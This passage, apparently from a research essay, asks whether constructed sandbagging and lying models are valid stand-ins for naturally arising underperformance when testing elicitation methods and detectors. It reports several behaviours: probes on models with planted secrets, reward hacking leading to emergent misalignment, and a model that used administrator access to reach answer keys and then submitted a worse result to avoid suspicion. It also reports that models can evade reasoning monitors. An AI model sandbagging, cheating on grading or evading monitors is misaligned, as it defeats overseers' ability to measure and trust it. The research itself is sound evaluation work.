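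The "Did you lie?" probe, by contrast, performed better on the prompted versions than on the trained ones. On the prompted versions, its balanced accuracy was 0.85 and its AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.93. Cooney and colleagues conclude that its weaker performance on the trained versions is consistent with an effect of fine-tuning. But the drop is modest, as Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate from a published figure that its AUROC on the trained gender models was about 0.83, which is 0.07 to 0.10 lower.

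The two versions also differ in where the model gets the belief. In the prompted version, the prompt includes the statement that the user is a woman and an instruction to deny knowing it, so the model can contradict a sentence it has just read. The fine-tuned model has no such sentence and must rely on its weights. The drop may therefore reflect this difference rather than whether someone planted the belief. A naturally arising lie usually has no written instruction behind it either, which would make the fine-tuned model the better stand-in.

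One of Hollinsworth and colleagues' models provides evidence that topic and format do not fully explain the probe's results. They trained it to recommend a fictional company, Bird Labs, when its instructions describe the user as a business customer, and to behave normally when they describe the user as a free customer. The weights and questions are the same in both cases, and the instructions differ by one line. The probe's AUROC for denials of the goal was 0.997 with business customers and 0.745 with free ones. At the same threshold, it flagged 94 per cent of denials to business customers and 2 per cent of denials to free ones.

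A constant trace of fine-tuning is present in both conditions, so it cannot explain this difference. The probe appears to respond to whether the hidden goal is active, but this single pair of conditions cannot show whether it detects the lie or only the goal. Both conditions use the same model with a planted goal, so the test also does not show whether an unplanted goal would look similar.

On balance, topic, format and wording explain many of the failures at least as well as planting does. The evidence that fine-tuning itself alters the representation comes mainly from one probe on models with two closely related secrets. Cooney and colleagues add that their method probably produces trained lies that resemble prompted ones, and that lying learned at other stages of training might have "qualitatively different internal representations".

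### Do different components do the work?

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* offers some evidence about components from a network analysis of sandbagging. It examines attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from one token to another. A large model has hundreds or thousands of them. The analysis links heads into a network when their activations vary together across questions. The researchers used activations from honest answers to group closely linked heads into communities, then counted the links within these communities when the same model was sandbagging.

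Attention heads within the same community were less connected when the models sandbagged, in all 16 combinations of four models and four ways of finding communities. The average share of possible links fell by 0.31 to 1.66 percentage points, whereas rephrasing the honest prompt changed it by at most 0.24 points. Switching off the heads that had lost the most links restored more of the suppressed performance than switching off randomly chosen heads.

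The sandbagging in this comparison was prompted, with the weights unchanged. The pattern therefore shows how a model's internal processing changes when it is instructed to fail, but by itself it is not evidence about trained or naturally arising underperformance.

The researchers did test elicitation on trained models. They combined each of two prompting methods with switching off the selected heads in four password-locked or circuit-broken Mistral models. Switching off the heads added between 0 and 1.35 percentage points to what prompting achieved alone, compared with between 2.7 and 11.8 points in the prompted Mistral model.

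Heads that matter under an instruction may therefore matter less in a trained lock. The comparison is loose, because the prompted and locked Mistral models were not matched versions of one model. On the password-locked models, training small adjustments to the selected heads raised accuracy to about 52 per cent, compared with 18 to 28 per cent for full fine-tuning. But training can create a new route around a lock, so this gain does not show that the lock depended on those heads.

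The single-layer edits worked on most ordinary locks but on no circuit-broken ones, which is further evidence that constructed sandbaggers can differ in how they suppress an ability, even when their scores are similar. Naturally arising sandbagging could resemble any of them or none, and neither experiment included a case of it.

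## How could commutability be tested, and what can be done where it fails?

A commutability test needs naturally arising cases, and evaluators know of very few. For each case, they have to know that the model underperforms and that nobody trained it to, but not by how much it underperforms, because the test only compares two procedures. Their evidence must come from outside those two procedures. If evaluators accept a model as a natural case only because fine-tuning raised its score, all their natural cases will respond well to fine-tuning, whether or not that is typical.

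### Where natural cases could come from

Users sometimes discover an ability after a model's release, by finding a prompt that the evaluators never tried. If the developer has kept that version of the model, evaluators can run both procedures on it. The successful prompt proves that the model had the ability, provided that the prompt did not supply it, but a better prompt might reveal more. Most of these cases would probably be ordinary under-elicitation, so they could not show whether a lock is a good stand-in for anything else.

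Refusals are easier to verify, because developers can remove them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview explains that tests of biological risk are prone to refusals, which lower the score. Anthropic therefore also runs the tests on a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has been further trained to remove its safeguards against harmful requests. The difference between the two versions' scores is a rough estimate of how much ability the refusals were hiding, since the extra training may have changed other things too.

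Failed unlearning is probably the most practical source, because researchers can produce many cases. They would apply ordinary deletion methods to many models, trying to remove the knowledge, and any that survived would be hidden unintentionally. The version from before the deletion shows roughly what the model could once do. If fine-tuning brings the knowledge back, researchers have to check that it didn't teach the subject afresh, for example by giving the same fine-tuning to a model that never knew the subject. When fine-tuning is one of the two procedures being compared, they need evidence from a third method, such as steering.

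Reinforcement learning can produce natural cases of misbehaviour. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) studied models that learned to cheat on programming tasks in Anthropic's training environments and then misbehaved in unrelated tests. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) repeated the experiment with four openly available models and made the tasks vulnerable to three ways of cheating. In one version, the prompt described these methods but asked the model not to use them. In another, the model first trained on about 70,000 invented documents about the methods.

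The cheating is partly planted, since the researchers supplied the opportunity and the knowledge. The wider misbehaviour arose naturally, as in other cases of emergent misalignment, but inconsistently. With the invented documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat and the two GPT-OSS models did not. The Olmo models' average rate of misbehaviour ended up between 5.7 and 12.8 per cent, mostly because of a single test. Researchers could use such models to check detectors of misbehaviour, but not methods for finding hidden ability, because cheating makes a model's score too high rather than too low.

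A model's written reasoning can include an intention to underperform, though well-known examples come from staged situations. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review of research on AI scheming, describes two. In one, researchers instructed the model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information. In the other, they told the model that its goal was to advance mathematical research and that it would not be deployed if it got more than half the answers right. The model then did worse and wrote that it needed to do so.

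Such statements are unreliable in both directions. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that models declared an intention to sandbag and then wrote correct code anyway. In some of Golechha and colleagues' runs, the model reasoned honestly towards a solution and then cheated. Evaluators would therefore need a drop in the score as well as a stated intention. A score far below chance would be evidence independent of what the model writes, but when the small models in *Below-Chance Blindness* were told to underperform, they favoured particular answer positions rather than avoiding the right answers.

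### One possible case in 1,000 transcripts

The best-documented suspected case of underperformance that nobody planted comes from the Mythos Preview system card. Anthropic examined 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests: all 403 from non-biological tests of the finished model, and a random 597 from biological tests of a helpful-only version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated each transcript for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low helpfulness, and a researcher reviewed the twenty that scored above a low threshold.

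Most of the transcripts showed something other than sandbagging. In five, the model submitted a good answer and only afterwards said it refused to take part. In four, it found a way to cheat, decided against it on ethical grounds and submitted a worse answer. Anthropic classed one transcript as possible sandbagging.

In that test, Mythos Preview had to train a model on some data and submit its predictions for other data. It used administrator access to find the correct answers and the grading code, which helped it train unfairly accurate models. The best had an error close to zero. Mythos Preview wrote that this might look suspicious if a person checked, and eventually submitted a version with an error of 0.89. According to its reasoning, even an error of 3.71 would clearly have passed.

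Anthropic found this concerning and had not seen it in similar tests of earlier Claude models. But it does not regard the case as a central example of sandbagging, because the stated motive was to avoid suspicion of cheating, not to appear less capable. The marking code also contained a comment about the possibility of models using this exploit, which Mythos Preview took as a sign that it might be allowed.

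The case would be of little use in a commutability test. The model passed the task by cheating, so its result did not hide an ability that the task was supposed to measure. The only evidence of its motive is its own reasoning. The case is also a single episode in one model, and it might not happen again if evaluators ran the test with different procedures.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports that monitoring of the model's use inside the company found no sandbagging.

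### The cases nobody finds

If monitoring finds no sandbagging, sandbagging may be rare or the monitoring may have missed it. OpenAI admitted that if its model GPT-6 Astra sandbagged covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it", as quoted in Transformer, a publication about AI. OpenAI also warns, in a change log in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

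This creates a selection problem, because evaluators know only of the natural cases that current methods could find. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects developers to catch conscious sandbagging over time, but not underperformance from a lack of motivation, which thezvi thinks clearly exists to some extent. A model that tries less hard may never write anything suspicious. If so, collecting cases by reading models' reasoning would miss most underperformance of this kind.

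Selection can make a bad stand-in look better than it is. In the earlier invented example, fine-tuning raised the scores of natural cases by an average of 8 points, with a standard deviation of 12, and raised the locked model's score by 45. If the natural gains are normally distributed and evaluators notice only cases that gain at least 20 points, they notice about one case in six, with an average gain of about 26 points. The difference between the locked model's gain and the average natural gain then appears to be about 19 points instead of 37.

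Evaluators can reduce the problem by choosing cases based on their history instead of on problems someone has noticed. For example, they could include every model from a certain period that went through unlearning, whether or not anyone had noticed surviving knowledge. They could also search old records. thezvi points out that in one evaluation, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and that Anthropic noticed only during a large retrospective review. Evaluators who have to rely on cases that somebody happened to find should at least record how each one was found. If cases found by reading transcripts give different results from cases found by users, the way they were found probably affects the results.

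### A study step by step

A study of failed unlearning could follow the IFCC test closely.

1. Choose the two procedures, for example the best score with prompting and the score after fine-tuning on a few correct answers. Write down the prompts, the examples and the number of attempts, so that every model gets the same treatment.
2. Collect models that went through unlearning, from as many developers and base models as possible. Use a third method to establish which of them still have the knowledge.
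3. Build the constructed models on the same base models, using several planting methods. These could include a password lock that imitates a weaker model, underperformance learned through reinforcement learning, and a student distilled from a locked teacher.
4. Adjust the constructed models until they underperform about as much as the natural cases, then check the match on questions that played no part in the adjustment. Szablewski and colleagues add that matching at a single level cannot show how the strength of a behaviour affects the readings, and they suggest training each family of models at several levels.
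5. Make a harmless twin for every constructed model, trained in the same way but on good answers. The natural cases need twins too, such as models that went through the same unlearning procedure for an unrelated subject.
6. Fix the largest acceptable difference in advance, based on the decision that the evaluation is meant to inform.
7. Run both procedures on all the models without telling the people who run them which are which. Then calculate the difference in bias, *d*, and its uncertainty separately for each planting method.

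The twins matter even when the training looks harmless. Golechha and colleagues repeated their reinforcement learning with the opportunities to cheat removed, and one of the models that could not cheat still drifted slightly towards misbehaviour. Without that comparison, they would have blamed the whole change on cheating. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) uses a weaker control, runs that could have cheated but never learned to. Its misalignment scores rose clearly when models began to cheat, and the control runs showed no such rise. But whatever kept those runs from learning to cheat might also have kept them from misbehaving.

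Each planting method gets a verdict of commutable, non-commutable or inconclusive. An inconclusive verdict is a normal outcome in laboratory medicine, and Deprez and colleagues have an abbreviation for "further investigations needed". Evaluators would be wrong to count an inconclusive result as a pass, since a study with very few natural cases will almost always be inconclusive.

Testing many planting methods also raises the risk that an unsuitable one passes by chance. The IFCC test has about a 5 per cent chance of passing a material that lies just outside the limit. If seven planting methods were all just outside it and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30 per cent. Researchers who select a method from such a study should confirm it on new natural cases.

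### How many cases it would take

The required number depends on how much natural cases differ from each other. Suppose that their gains from fine-tuning again have a standard deviation of 12 points, and that researchers fine-tune enough copies of the constructed model to reduce its uncertainty to 1 point. With *n* natural cases, the uncertainty of the difference is

*u*(*d*) = √(12²/*n* + 1²)

and the constructed model passes if the whole interval *d* ± 1.9*u*(*d*) lies within the limit. The table shows how many natural cases would give a truly commutable model an 80 per cent chance of passing.

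| Largest acceptable difference | True difference | Natural cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0 points | 17 |
| 10 points | 5 points | 62 |
| 5 points | 0 points | 98 |

Researchers can't assume that the true difference is zero, so about 60 cases is a reasonable target for the looser limit. They would need that many for each of the five kinds of underperformance described earlier, or about 300 in total.

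These figures assume that the cases are independent, but models from one developer share data, training methods and often a common ancestor. Suppose that 60 cases come from six developers, ten from each, and that gains correlate at 0.3 between models from the same developer. The 60 cases then provide only as much information as 60/(1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 16, independent cases.

Repeating the measurements would not make up for this. Deprez and colleagues calculate that when an assay's standard deviation equals the largest acceptable difference, laboratories need to measure each batch of a material 44 times for a 90 per cent chance of confirming that two equivalent batches match. Evaluators could easily run an AI model 44 times, but doing so would reduce only measurement noise.

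A group with access to several developers' models could collect 60 cases of failed unlearning, but not 60 cases of strategic sandbagging. Anthropic's search found one doubtful case in 1,000 transcripts. At that rate, finding 60 would take about 60,000 transcripts, all from a single model. Outside researchers would also need weights for fine-tuning and probes, and developers rarely release the weights of their most advanced models.

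### What to do when a constructed model fails

If the test shows a clear difference, evaluators could in principle correct for it, as laboratories sometimes do. In the invented example, they could subtract 37 points from the locked model's gain to predict the average gain for a natural case. But they would have to measure natural cases to learn that figure. A group with enough natural cases to make the correction could test its methods on them directly and would have less need for the locked model. The correction might still be useful when natural cases are hard to measure repeatedly.

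For most evaluators, a varied panel of constructed models is a more realistic option. Suppose a detector catches between 55 and 95 per cent of the models in the panel, depending on how their builders planted the underperformance. An evaluator might take 55 per cent as a cautious estimate for natural cases. This is justified only if natural cases fall within the panel's range, which the panel cannot show. Adding planting methods makes that assumption more plausible, especially if the methods differ in ways known to change readings.

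Builders could also try to make the panel more representative by imitating how a natural case would arise. Golechha and colleagues argue that if a constructed model has roughly the same training history as the future models it stands for, its internal representations should roughly match too, though they acknowledge that nobody has those models for comparison. Their own results are a reason for caution, because nearly the same training history led to a different outcome. MacDiarmid and colleagues had reported that training on the invented documents did not by itself increase misbehaviour, but when Golechha and colleagues repeated it, misbehaviour increased in two of the four models.

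Evaluators can instead narrow their claim to what they tested, replacing "this detector catches 95 per cent of sandbagging models" with "this detector catches 95 per cent of models locked by these three methods". The narrower claim is directly useful when a developer may be deliberately hiding a capability. Researchers can also use it to compare two versions of a detector on the same models. Anyone deciding whether to release a model would still have to judge the risk from naturally arising cases separately.

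A developer may be able to avoid relying on detection, in which case it does not matter whether detectors carry over from constructed models to natural cases. For the short term, Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on correct demonstrations of the test tasks, to remove any sandbagging that might be there. The developer then does not need to know whether a model was sandbagging, and a false alarm does no harm. But the evidence that this works comes from password-locked models, which may be easier to unlock than natural cases, so it is still unclear whether the training would also elicit capabilities that a model hides naturally.

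### When a failure still counts

Even a constructed model that is not commutable can disprove the claim that a method reveals every hidden capability. One locked model whose ability the method fails to reveal is enough, provided the builders show that the ability was still there, for example by using the password, and that the evaluators applied the method properly.

To conclude that the method would also fail on natural cases, evaluators must assume that the constructed model is no harder for that method than the natural cases are. That assumption is plausible for fine-tuning on weak demonstrations, which could not fully unlock some models with simple password locks. It is doubtful for reading transcripts, because a natural sandbagger might explain itself in writing, as Mistral Large did and Cedar did not.

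OpenAI draws a conclusion of this limited kind in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra. Its tests indicate that models of this class could evade the systems that monitor their written reasoning, but largely when evaluators had instructed the model to do so. This is enough to refute a claim that the model cannot evade monitoring, but it does not show how often the model would try without being told to. The overview also reports that Astra was less likely overall than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions. But Apollo, an outside evaluator quoted by Transformer, warned that low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model so often recognised that it was being tested.
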